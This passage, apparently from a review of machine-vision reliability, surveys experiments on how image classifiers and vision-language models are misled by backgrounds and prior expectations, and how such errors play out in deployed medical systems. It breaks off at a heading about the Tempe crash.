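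Davenport and Mary Potter avoided the problem in experiments published in 2004 by not naming any object in advance. Twelve people saw 28 colour photographs for 80 milliseconds each and typed the name of the object in the foreground. Half the objects suited their setting, such as a zebra on the African plains, and half did not, such as a zebra in a living room. People correctly named 82% of the objects that suited their setting and 68% of those that did not. *The influence of scene context on object recognition* reports 77.4% and 56.0% in a 2013 replication with Italian speakers. Both groups were small, but the effect was large and in the same direction in each.

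These people saw each picture only briefly. Mayo and colleagues found that people given 10 seconds recognised nearly every object in a set of pictures that included objects in unusual settings. If a person checked a classifier's uncertain cases without hurrying, a strange background would probably lower their accuracy by far less than 14 points.

### Animals in front of new cameras

Beery and colleagues' test on wildlife photographs is the least controlled of the machine experiments. Their classifier made more than twice as many errors on pictures from unfamiliar cameras, but those cameras also differed in type, angle and lighting, so the background may not be the only cause.

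The pictures allow a realistic comparison with the biologists who normally identify the animals. A triggered camera takes up to five pictures, about a second apart. When biologists cannot identify an animal in one picture, they often look at an easier one from the same sequence and follow the animal from frame to frame. The classifier classified each picture separately.

Beery and colleagues tested how much the extra pictures could help by taking the classifier's most confident answer from each sequence. The error fell from 41.0% to 34.5% at unfamiliar cameras, and from 19.1% to 17.7% at familiar ones. When they counted a sequence as correct if the classifier was right on any of its pictures, the error was still 28.7% at unfamiliar cameras and 14.9% at familiar ones. Some of a biologist's advantage therefore comes from having more information, but a classifier with the same pictures would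 still do much worse at a new location.

### An elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, controlled the change more tightly by pasting one object into an otherwise unaltered photograph. They tested object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. When they moved an elephant around a living room, a leading detector missed it in some positions and labelled it a chair in another. With the elephant present, the detector also missed a cup and a book it had previously found, and changed its label for a chair to a couch.

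To see how common such effects were, the team moved pasted objects across 29 pictures. By a fairly loose criterion, the pasted object changed the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of positions. When the team left out positions where the pasted object overlapped any of the originals, the figure was 4.5%. Most of the disruption therefore came from covering the original objects, which would also make them harder for a person to see.

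Pixels that do not belong to an object can change how a detector labels it. In one picture, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Erasing everything outside the cat's bounding box made no difference, but also erasing the pixels inside the box that were not part of the cat changed the label to "cat". Then filling the area outside the box with random noise changed the label to "dog".

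Unfamiliar combinations of objects cannot be the whole explanation, because detectors also made mistakes when Rosenfeld and colleagues copied an object to another place in its own photograph. The sharp edges left by pasting may have contributed. In the 1982 experiment, by contrast, a misplaced object did not make students worse at finding the normal objects around it, but that experiment used line drawings, which are hard to compare with photographs.

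### Swapping the background

Pasting itself can lower accuracy, so an experiment needs a comparison in which the researchers have pasted the object onto a suitable background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, made one with ImageNet pictures from nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. They cut out the objects and put each one on a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a class chosen at random. Their measure of reliance on the background was

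background gap = accuracy on same-class backgrounds − accuracy on random-class backgrounds

The gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on pictures from the nine classes. The most accurate ImageNet-trained network correctly classified 96.8% of the original pictures, 85.4% of those given another background from the same class, and 77.6% of those given a background from a random class. Switching to another background of the right class accounted for 11 of the 19 points lost, and the background's class for only 8. The 8-point loss slightly understates the effect of a wrong background, because about one in nine random backgrounds happened to be of the right class.

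Some backgrounds did much more harm than others. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues could find at least one background that made a network answer with the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure because they searched many backgrounds for each object, so it gives little indication of how often a classifier would meet such a picture. More accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps in accuracy between matching and random backgrounds, so their better scores on the ordinary test had not come simply from relying more on backgrounds.

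### Waterbirds

The networks in the background-swapping experiment learned associations that were already in their training photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an association between bird and background into the training set. For their Waterbirds dataset, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water. The classifier must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Most birds in the training set are on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land.

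With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 averaged 97.3% accuracy on new pictures but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 of waterbirds on land. It had apparently memorised those 56 without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

Sagawa and colleagues tried minimising the loss on the worst group instead of the average over all pictures:

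loss = the largest of the four groups' average losses

A network that fits every training picture has almost no training loss on any group, so this change makes little difference. It helped more when the team also kept the network from fitting the training pictures perfectly, by putting a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst group |
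|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Worst-group loss | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Worst-group loss, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Worst-group loss, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With ordinary training, the penalty made the network perform much worse on the worst group. The network could no longer memorise the exceptions, and because they were so few, doing badly on them barely lowered its average performance. The worst-group method avoids this, but someone has to record the background of every training picture.

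### People and networks on the same altered scenes

A few studies showed people and networks the same altered scenes. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) varied the surroundings of objects in photographs. In *When Pigs Fly* (2021), Bomatter and colleagues used computer-generated homes in which objects could float, be the wrong size or appear in the wrong room.

In both studies, people and networks did worse when the surroundings were wrong, but people remained more accurate than standard networks. Each team also designed a network to combine evidence from the object and its surroundings, and reported that it came close to human accuracy. The 2019 network had one stream for the object and another for the context, and the team did not retrain it for each experiment. The comparison somewhat favours the new networks because the teams that built them also devised the tests, but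 it does suggest that a network can use context without being misled as easily as standard networks are.

A comparison between people and networks can be unfair even when both see the same scenes. *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* (2020) tested both on objects placed against white, suitable and unsuitable backgrounds. People saw a small object in one of nine positions for 32 milliseconds, while the networks received a larger object in the centre. Comparing their accuracy directly would be unfair to the people, but the study can show how each responds to a change of background. It found that deeper networks separate objects from backgrounds better.

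### Retraining only the last layer

A network that misclassifies waterbirds pictured on land may never have learned what a waterbird looks like, or it may have learned this but given the background more weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson distinguished between these possibilities in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022).

The last layer of a network is a linear classifier, which turns a list of features, f₁, f₂ and so on, into a score for each class:

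score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

The researchers trained a network as usual, then froze everything except these weights. They then fitted new weights on a small set of labelled pictures in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and on water. The background doesn't help predict the label in such a set, so background features get little weight. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the weight on grass would fall from 2.94 to zero, while the weight on the animal's shape would stay at 2.20.

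This restored much of the lost accuracy and matched or outperformed more complicated methods. New weights cannot add a feature that the rest of the network does not compute, so the network must already have been computing the object features, but ordinary training had given them too little weight.

The result seems to conflict with the experiments by Shah and colleagues, in which networks ignored every feature except the simplest. One likely reason is that networks tested on Waterbirds have usually been trained on ImageNet first, and may have learned to recognise birds there. The standard network that Li and colleagues trained from scratch on Waterbirds did much worse on the worst group than the ResNet-50 used by Sagawa and colleagues.

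The method also needs pictures that break the association between animal and background. Someone has to suspect that the classifier relies on the background, find enough pictures of waterbirds on land, and record which ones they are. A developer who has never thought of cows on beaches would have no reason to collect pictures of them.

### CLIP and newer models

CLIP did well on earlier tests of unusual backgrounds, but researchers had largely designed those tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), Wang and colleagues looked for CLIP's own weaknesses. They sorted animal photographs by background and, for each species, paired one background with another on which a CLIP model was much less accurate, such as snow with grass for polar bears. Other CLIP models, trained on different data, also did worse on the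 second background, while ImageNet classifiers were less affected by the change.

That contrast arose partly because the team chose pictures that were hard for CLIP. The results show that CLIP has learned shortcuts from the web that an ImageNet-based test can miss, but not that it relies on backgrounds more than other models do. Larger models and better training data reduced the problem.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured how accuracy falls as an object's background becomes less suitable. They pasted objects onto 260 backgrounds to make 953,862 pictures, and ranked each object by its similarity to the one originally there. Classes counted as similar if ten ImageNet classifiers had similar last-layer weights for them. Accuracy fell steadily as similarity decreased in all 35 models tested, including a CLIP model, and was about 9 to 19 points lower for the least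 similar objects than for the most similar. The average fall was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after the team adjusted for the size and position of the objects and for how hard each object and background was in general.

The models mostly date from 2023 or earlier, and Bersch and colleagues did not test people. Their distance scale also reflects how classifiers group things. When they ranked the objects by distance in WordNet instead, the curve had a different shape, so people may not be able to predict from common sense which backgrounds will cause errors. On some backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones, accuracy instead rose as the object became less similar.

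Removing the background does not always help. The same models were 12 to 16 points less accurate when the object appeared on a plain or noisy background than in its original photograph. People in Davenport and Potter's experiments named objects more accurately without a background, identifying 91% of them, perhaps because a clear outline is especially useful in a brief glimpse.

Chat models differ in this respect. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) had two models choose an object's name from eight options, with the scene either visible or replaced by grey. Without the scene, LLaVA 1.5 improved from 62% to 71%, while the newer InternVL3.5 fell from 91% to 76%. The scenes were ordinary ones, where the surroundings are usually a good guide. Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) found in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*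 that surroundings that do not fit can distract chat models. The results of Gairola and colleagues with unusual companions show that current models still have this weakness.

### Using context or failing to discount it

A classifier that ignored backgrounds would avoid these errors but make others. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on pictures with random backgrounds, which gave no clue to what the object was. On new pictures of that kind, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than an ordinarily trained network, but it was less accurate on the original photographs. The team found that the background misled a network in few of the original photographs, while about 35% seemed to need the background for a correct answer. That figure is probably too high, because it includes pictures that the network got wrong only because cutting and pasting had damaged them. Even so, the background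 helps far more often than it harms on ordinary photographs.

Using scene context is therefore less of a problem than failing to discount it when the object points to another answer. The results of last-layer retraining support this view, and Bersch and colleagues found more direct evidence inside a vision transformer. They identified which class each image patch supported at successive stages of processing. In some misclassified pictures, many patches supported the correct class even though the model's final answer was wrong. The team raised accuracy by 5.7 points with a simple rule that sometimes switched to the model's second choice, depending partly on how compactly the supporting patches were grouped. They chose the rule's settings using the same pictures, so the gain on new ones may be smaller.

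But most of the fall in accuracy as backgrounds became less suitable came from other pictures, in which few patches supported the correct object. The background may have affected the patches themselves, since a transformer exchanges information between them at every stage, or the object may have been hard to recognise without help from its surroundings. Better weighting of the patches at the end would not correct these errors.

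The two kinds of error also need different help from a person. When many patches supported the object, the correct class was among the model's five best guesses 98.7% of the time, so a person could usually pick it from those five. When few patches supported the object, the correct class was among the five only 37% of the time, so a person would often have to name the object without the model's suggestions.

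## Tests of whether vision-language models apply common sense to the picture in front of them

The text that vision-language models learn from contains many everyday facts, such as that dogs have four legs or that a baseball game needs a ball. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) gave eight chat models multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with random noise in place of the ordinary pictures. The models still got about 95% right on average.

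Such knowledge can help when a picture is unclear, but a model has to weigh it correctly against what the picture shows. For the question of whether an object is present, the correct weighing is

odds after looking = odds from the scene × evidence from the pixels

where the last term is how many times likelier the pixels are if the object is there than if it is not. Suppose that a baseball field makes a ball nine times as likely to be present as absent, and that the pixels, which show no ball, are 30 times likelier if there is none. The odds of a ball are then 9 × 1/30 = 0.3, a probability of 23%, so the right answer is no. A model that gave the scene twice its proper weight would multiply by nine twice, get odds of 2.7, and report a ball with a probability of 73%. It would be right about baseball and wrong about the picture.

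Common sense can fail in three ways, which the example of the child at the front door with a round, blurred shape in a net bag illustrates. With missing knowledge, the model never learned that people carry footballs in net bags. With unused knowledge, it could state this fact if asked, but it calls the shape a melon. With overriding knowledge, it answers "football" although the bag plainly holds a melon. Most tests look for overriding knowledge because researchers can provoke it by altering something familiar. They can also rule out missing knowledge by checking that the model gets the unaltered version right.

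### Objects that do not suit the scene

In *COOCo*, Merlo and colleagues found that unsuitable scenes distracted chat models and that a fitting scene helps them name an object. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested for the same distraction with yes-or-no questions. They took 50 questions whose answers fit the scene, then changed the object but kept the picture. For a photograph of a baseball field, they replaced "Is there a baseball bat?" with "Is there a vehicle?", and the answer to both was yes. For a field with a cow, they asked about a sheep instead of a truck, and the answer to both was no.

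They then built a larger test of 2,000 questions from 1,000 photographs. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed objects and false reports into one number. Guessing would score about 50.

| Model | 50 questions, expected objects | Same pictures, unexpected answers | Larger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 60.8 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.0 | 58.3 | 79.6 |
| InternVL3-9B | 96.0 | 58.0 | 76.9 |
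| Janus-Pro-7B | 96.0 | 58.0 | 74.8 |

The fall of almost 40 points is far too large to be chance, even with only 50 questions. But the team picked those questions by hand, and the larger test better shows how the models do on a wide range of pictures.

In the larger test, Li and colleagues based the questions whose answer was yes on smaller objects in each photograph, so some misses may be due to size. To select those objects, they gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects and kept the smaller ones that it predicted would be absent. This may have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage, because the test used objects that GPT-5 itself had failed to predict.

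The models made both errors that the weighing formula predicts. GPT-5 missed a prominent train in an office and reported a sports ball on a baseball field that had none. Further training on 600 such examples improved Qwen3-VL-8B's score, so developers can at least partly correct the weighting.

### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, created a sharper conflict between what models know and what a picture shows by altering familiar things, for example giving a puma a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly, so missing knowledge does not explain the results below.

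| Subject | Typical change | Accuracy | Expected but wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | one leg added | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | one stripe or circle added | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | one star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | one piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | one row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | lines or circles made truly unequal | 50.9% | 49.1% |
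| Patterned grids | one cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Average | | 17.1% | 75.7% |

If anything, the average overstates how well the models do. The illusion questions have only two possible answers, and half of them show the original illusion, so a model can score 50% on them by always giving the textbook answer. Without these questions, average accuracy is about 11%.

Not all seven subjects test common sense. The team invented the patterned grids, so any expectation about a cell came from its neighbours in the same picture. The game boards include Go boards with around 19 lines in each direction, and a model might miscount those lines even if it had learned nothing about Go.

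The team also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Averaged over all seven subjects, the models' accuracy was 100% on the originals and 25% on the altered versions. Guessing would have given 50%. In another test, the models saw the original animal next to the altered one and had to say whether the two had the same number of legs. They correctly answered no only 12% of the time.

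When Vo and colleagues told the models not to assume anything from prior knowledge and to answer only from what was visible, accuracy rose by less than two points. Asking the models to double-check raised it by less than three. Most of their errors are therefore probably not explained by their taking a question about an edited picture of a puma to be about pumas in general, which have four legs.

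Removing the background helped much more. The team cut the photographed objects out of their surroundings and redrew the flags, boards and other abstract pictures without their usual setting. Average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of expected but wrong answers fell from 76% to 35%. Unlike the swapped backgrounds that mislead ordinary classifiers, the original backgrounds suited their subjects. They probably lowered accuracy by making the subject easier to recognise, which prompted the usual answer.

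However, on balance, fewer than a third of the pictures changed from wrong to right. The share of answers that were neither correct nor expected grew from about 7% to 27%, so many of the models' answers no longer matched the expected one but were still wrong.

GPT-5, released later in 2025, averaged 31%. It answered correctly for 85% of the altered chess positions but only 5% of the animals.

### What drives the error

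In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) studied the causes with newer models and more varied pictures. They made 554 pairs, each with an ordinary picture and one with the wrong number of some part, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. Sixteen models chose from four possible counts. Fourteen had publicly available weights, and the other two, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, were the newest models in any of the tests described here.

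The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. They gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered pictures, and these answers made up 77% of their errors. Sonnet 5 was the most accurate on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones, while the much smaller Gemma 4 31B scored 64.6%. High accuracy on ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model has counted anything.

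The tests differ too much to treat the rise from 17% to about 50% as progress between 2025 and 2026. Vo and colleagues mostly changed a count by one, while many of the changes in *CounterCount* are larger and easier to notice. Giving the models four answers to choose from made little difference, since they averaged 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves.

Alzahrani and colleagues then looked for what triggers the usual count. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the trigger seems to be the model's recognition of the parrot in the picture. They tried four ways of weakening its effect:

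| Change | Models | Gain on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to count | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Warn that some pictures have unrealistic counts | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Increase attention to the parts to count | 14 | 3.3 points |

The last change needs some explanation. A transformer gives each patch of a picture a share of its attention, which determines how much that patch influences the next step of processing. In two models that the team examined, the parts to count had received 20% and 35% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. The team therefore multiplied the weight of those patches by a factor α in selected parts of the network. If the patches had a share a before, their new share is

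αa / (αa + 1 − a)

With α = 3, a share of 10% becomes 25%. The intervention adds no information, so any gain must come from evidence the model already had but was not using. The team tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best, so the gain in the table is close to the largest this method can produce.

All four changes helped, which supports the view that recognition triggers a remembered answer. But each recovered only about a tenth of the 42-point fall, so most of the error remains unexplained. The gain in the table comes from four models in the Qwen and Gemma families. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 ran with reasoning switched off, and they might do better with it on.

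Vo and colleagues offer more direct evidence that the visual information is present. They trained a simple linear classifier on the output of the image encoder, the part of a vision-language model that turns pixels into numbers, from a small model, LLaVA-OneVision. The classifier could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. The complete model was right 50% of the time, because it answered "four" for nearly every picture. This suggests that the language part of the model discards information that the encoder captured.

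There are two reasons for caution. First, the five-legged animals had all been through an extra round of editing, and the linear classifier may have detected traces of that editing instead of the legs. Second, this small model also counts badly when no prior knowledge interferes. The same experiment with plain drawings of four or five rectangles avoids the editing problem, and nobody has strong expectations about rectangles, yet the complete model managed only 66% while the linear classifier reached 99%.

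The same may be true of larger models. When Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini two labelled examples and warned that the next animal had an unusual number of legs, the share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%. o4-mini had mostly stopped giving the expected answer, but it still could not count the legs. The same warning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 10% to 61%, which suggests that it could often count the legs but had not done so.

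Training a model to locate things before counting them seems to address both problems. Moondream, a model with only 2 billion parameters, marks the position of each item and counts the marks. It was right on 74% of the altered animals, while none of the five leading models reached 10%. Molmo 72B, a larger model of this kind, got 90% right when it marked positions, but it marked them for only about half of the questions in the whole test.

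Findings differ on whether larger models do better. Vo and colleagues found that in two open model families, the larger versions gave the expected answer more often than the smaller ones. Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite in most of the families they tested, but not in Gemma 3. Larger models probably have both stronger expectations and better vision, and the balance could differ between families.

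### Impossible scenes and student puzzles

A model that counts poorly could still describe strange scenes well. Lin and colleagues built a broader test, ContraSense, from generated pictures such as a boat in a bathroom, a black banana or a burning ice cube. Each picture comes with six multiple-choice questions, such as what the objects are, what colour they are and what is odd about the scene. GPT-4.1 was the best of the models at 60%, compared with 96% for people. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 52%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 47%, and four small open models between 36% and 54%. The study appeared in November 2026, but these models all date from 2025 or earlier, so it is not evidence about 2026 models.

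The 60% is also easy to misread, because the score depends on each picture's worst answer:

score = (1/N) × Σ min(p₁, p₂, …, p₆)

Here N is the number of pictures, and each p is 1 if the model answered that question correctly and 0 otherwise. A picture counts only if all six answers are right. If errors on the six questions were independent, a model that answered 92% of individual questions correctly would score 0.92⁶, or about 60%. By the same calculation, people's score of 96% corresponds to answering more than 99% of individual questions correctly. The gap between people and models is real, but requiring all six answers to be right makes it look much wider.

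Comparing the strange pictures with ordinary generated ones gives a fairer measure of the effect of strangeness. GPT-4.1 scored 86% on the ordinary pictures and 26 points lower on the strange ones, while the other models' scores fell by 33 to 45 points. For some of the strange pictures, Lin and colleagues also selected questions whose answers directly contradict expectation. GPT-4.1 answered 45% of these correctly, but only 35% of those about colour, where guessing among the five options would give 20%.

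GPT-4.1's results on two other types of question suggest that it may not always use relevant knowledge. It picked the right description of what was odd about a scene 72% of the time, but was right only 31% of the time when asked whether a particular object defied common sense. Identifying the oddity presumably requires knowledge of what is normal. But the questions also differ in wording and answer options, which could account for some of the difference.

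More recent models appear in *Blind-Spots-Bench*. Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Blind-Spots-Bench*, collected questions from students on a graduate course, who had to find problems that looked easy for people but defeated leading chatbots available around October 2025. Of the 235 questions that the team kept, only about 43 combine a picture with a question to answer in text. These are the results of some of the models on those questions, averaged over four attempts:

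| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0% |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9% |

The newer models do much better, but the improvement is exaggerated because the students chose questions that an older model had failed, which made the older models' scores artificially low. For the same reason, 67% is not an estimate of how often Gemini 3.1 Pro gets everyday pictures right. With so few questions, the standard error is more than six points, so the order of the top three models could easily be due to chance.

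The test also covers more than common sense, as many questions ask the model to count things in a picture. No model got more than 57% of the counting questions right. Santelmo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human scores for comparison, so the claim that people find the questions easy rests on the judgement of the students and the team. None of the studies tested the best models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

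### Which failures a human reviewer would catch

When a model makes a mistake because it lacks knowledge, a reviewer can correct it only if they have that knowledge. Almost anyone knows enough to do this for dogs and footballs, but not for specialised subjects. For those subjects, a better-informed model may help as much as a person would.

Errors are easier for a reviewer to catch when the model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it, since the reviewer only has to make the connection that the model missed. The reviewer may also know something about the occasion. For example, a staff member checking a gun alert at a school may know what students usually carry after football practice. The tests show little about how often models fail in this way, because nearly all of them use pictures in which general knowledge suggests the wrong answer. Measuring how often it happens would require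 unclear but ordinary pictures that a person can identify only by using general knowledge.

People are good at reporting what a picture shows, even when it contradicts what they know, if they have a moment to look. Vo and colleagues showed altered and unaltered animals to 78 people, who chose the number of legs from a list. With two seconds of viewing, people were right on 94% of the altered animals. With a fifth of a second, they were right on 50% and gave the usual count for 34%, so people in a hurry make the same mistake as the models. In *CounterCount*, people scored 97.5% on altered pictures. That score is based on the majority answer of 25 people who had first passed a test that included altered pictures, so a single unprepared reviewer would probably do somewhat worse.

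A reviewer still has to look at the picture, because when a model answers from common sense instead of the picture, its mistakes sound reasonable. Somebody who reads "four legs" beside a photograph of a dog has no reason to doubt it, and would be more likely to notice a fifth leg if they counted before seeing the model's answer. Missing parts may need particular care. In *CounterCount*, models gave the usual count for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added. Missing parts are also more likely than extra ones outside a laboratory, for example in photographs of damaged equipment.

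As with distorted pictures, a second model would be a poor substitute for the reviewer. The five models that Vo and colleagues tested gave the usual count for 80% to 100% of the altered animals, so any two of them would agree on the same wrong answer for most of the pictures. Asking one model repeatedly would not help much either, because o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 gave their most common answer 93% of the time on average over five runs of the whole test. When asked how confident they were, the two models gave an average of 91%, but only 18% of their answers were right. A system that sent a picture to a person only when the model reported low confidence would therefore miss most of these errors.

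## Failures recorded in deployed systems

Researchers chose, altered or generated most of the pictures in the experiments above, so the results are a poor guide to how often classifiers fail in ordinary work. Hospitals offer better evidence, because many do the same task with different equipment and patients, and doctors can check the answers. Public officials have also investigated two well-known failures outside medicine, a fatal car crash and a false gun alert at a school, in which what people did after the machine's error mattered as much as the error.

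### Pneumonia detectors at other hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their data were 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

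A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 on new X-rays from that hospital and 0.717 on X-rays from NIH. A network trained on X-rays from both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only about 1% of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

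The 0.931 is less impressive than it looks. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of NIH's, so a network could score well by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from. Networks trained to do this were right more than 99.9% of the time.

Consider a rule that gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low score. In the combined test set, Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of those without it. If ties count as half, the rule's AUC is

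0.92 × 0.80 + ½ (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) = 0.86

That is higher than the Mount Sinai network scored on its own hospital's patients, but the rule would be useless to a doctor, who needs to tell apart patients in the same hospital.

Zech and colleagues then changed the mix of training X-rays. When pneumonia was equally common in the X-rays from both hospitals, the network did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar ones. When they made pneumonia ten times as common in one hospital's X-rays as in the other's, the network's score on familiar X-rays rose, but the gain did not carry over to X-rays from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network was using the hospital as a shortcut, much as other classifiers use grass to recognise cows.

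The three sources labelled their X-rays by different methods, which may explain part of the drop in Indiana. The study did not test radiologists on the same X-rays, so we can't tell how many of the network's errors a person would have corrected.

### Reading the marks on an X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported nearly perfect results. The training X-rays with COVID-19 often came from different hospitals than those without it, so a network could get almost every answer right just by recognising the hospital.

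DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors of this kind and tested them on X-rays from other sources. The AUC fell from above 0.99 to below 0.8. To find out what the networks were using, they mapped which pixels most influenced the score. They also trained a second network to redraw an X-ray so that the detector would change its answer. Both methods pointed in part to the lungs, but also to the letters technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right, the edges of the picture, and the position of the patient's shoulders.

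Some of these shortcuts could also work at a new hospital. Very ill patients often have their X-rays taken in bed, which changes the position of their shoulders, and a network that relies on shoulder position might do well wherever staff follow the same practice. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warned that a good score at an outside hospital does not prove that a network has learned to recognise the disease. The network might still fail on a patient with mild COVID-19 who can stand for the X-ray, and a radiologist who knew how the image was taken would be better able to notice the problem.

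### Poor light in Thai clinics

Both X-ray studies used images that hospitals had already stored. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports observations of a system in daily use. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if untreated. Nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand photographed patients' eyes, and a Google system graded the photographs. In earlier tests on stored photographs, the system's sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes it detected) and specificity (the share of healthy eyes it cleared) were both above 90%.

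In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%) because it rated their quality as too poor to grade. Poor lighting was one cause. A patient's pupils open wider in the dark, which makes the retina easier to photograph, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. Other clinics used rooms where people were also doing other work.

Rejecting a blurred photograph is a sensible precaution, since the blur can hide disease. But the study's rules required nurses to refer the patient to an eye specialist whenever the system rejected a photograph, which meant a long trip to a hospital for some patients. This requirement frustrated nurses who could see that part of a rejected photograph was clear and showed no disease. The researchers later changed the rules so that a specialist would first review the rejected photographs with the patient's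 records.

That change turned the refusals into a form of deferral. It may have saved many unnecessary trips, but Beede and colleagues did not measure how accurately nurses or specialists could read the rejected photographs. Their evidence comes mostly from observation and interviews, which can show how a system fits into a clinic but not its error rate. The 21% figure is also specific to those rooms and cameras.

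### Medical systems since 2025

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing error rate for a similar Google system. The team randomly sampled about 1% of the patients screened at 45 sites in India between 2019 and 2023. Ophthalmologists in the United States graded the photographs of these 4,537 patients, and the team compared those grades with the system's.

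The system still performed well, with a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for the two most serious stages of the disease. The sample contained 146 patients at these stages, so the system missed the correct stage in about four of them, but it graded those patients as ill enough to need a referral.

About half of the patients whom the system placed in the serious group did not belong there, because serious disease was rare. Only 3.7% of patients had it, so even a false-alarm rate of 3.6% produced about as many false alarms as correct alarms. More importantly, the accuracy figures cover only the 3,941 patients with gradable photographs. The other 13% still needed someone to take a better picture or examine the eye.

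Performance also held up in a task that pathologists cannot do by eye. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer biomarker detection* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used slides of lung tumours to predict whether the cancer had a particular mutation. The AUC was 0.847 on slides from the hospital that developed the system, 0.870 on slides from elsewhere, and 0.890 in a trial that ran the system on new patients' slides without showing doctors the results. Nobody could have corrected the system's errors by looking at the slides more carefully, since only a laboratory test can confirm the mutation.

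Newer networks still pick up which hospital a slide came from. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten large networks trained on tissue slides. They checked whether each network's internal descriptions of slides were more similar within a tissue type or within a hospital. Tissue type outweighed the hospital in only one of the ten, and only slightly. When a classifier built on these descriptions mistook one cancer for another, it was often because the slide resembled slides of the other cancer from the same hospital.

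The findings are compatible because a network can encode which hospital an image came from without using that information. Even a network that does use it will score well as long as the hospital only weakly predicts the diagnosis.

### The Tempe crash

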